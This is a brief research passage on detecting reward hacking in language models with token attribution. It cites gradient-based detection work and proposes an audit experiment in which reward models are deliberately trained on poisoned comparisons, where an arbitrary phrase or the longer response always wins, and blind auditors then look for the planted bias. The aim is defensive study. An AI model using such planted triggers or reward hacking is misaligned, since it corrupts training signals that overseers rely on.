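No published work, at least among preprints since 2025, seems to have tested SHAP or token attribution as a detector of reward hacking in language models. Researchers have tried other signals, such as gradients in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026). The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work on monitoring a model's internal activations and on auditing models for hidden objectives.

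Researchers could start most easily with reward models, planting faults as in the game experiments. They could train some reward models on comparisons in which the response with an arbitrary phrase always wins, others on comparisons in which the longer response wins, and a control group on comparisons with neither bias. Auditors who don't know how each model was trained would then judge it from its token attributions. They should find the phrase easily, but could miss the preference for length.
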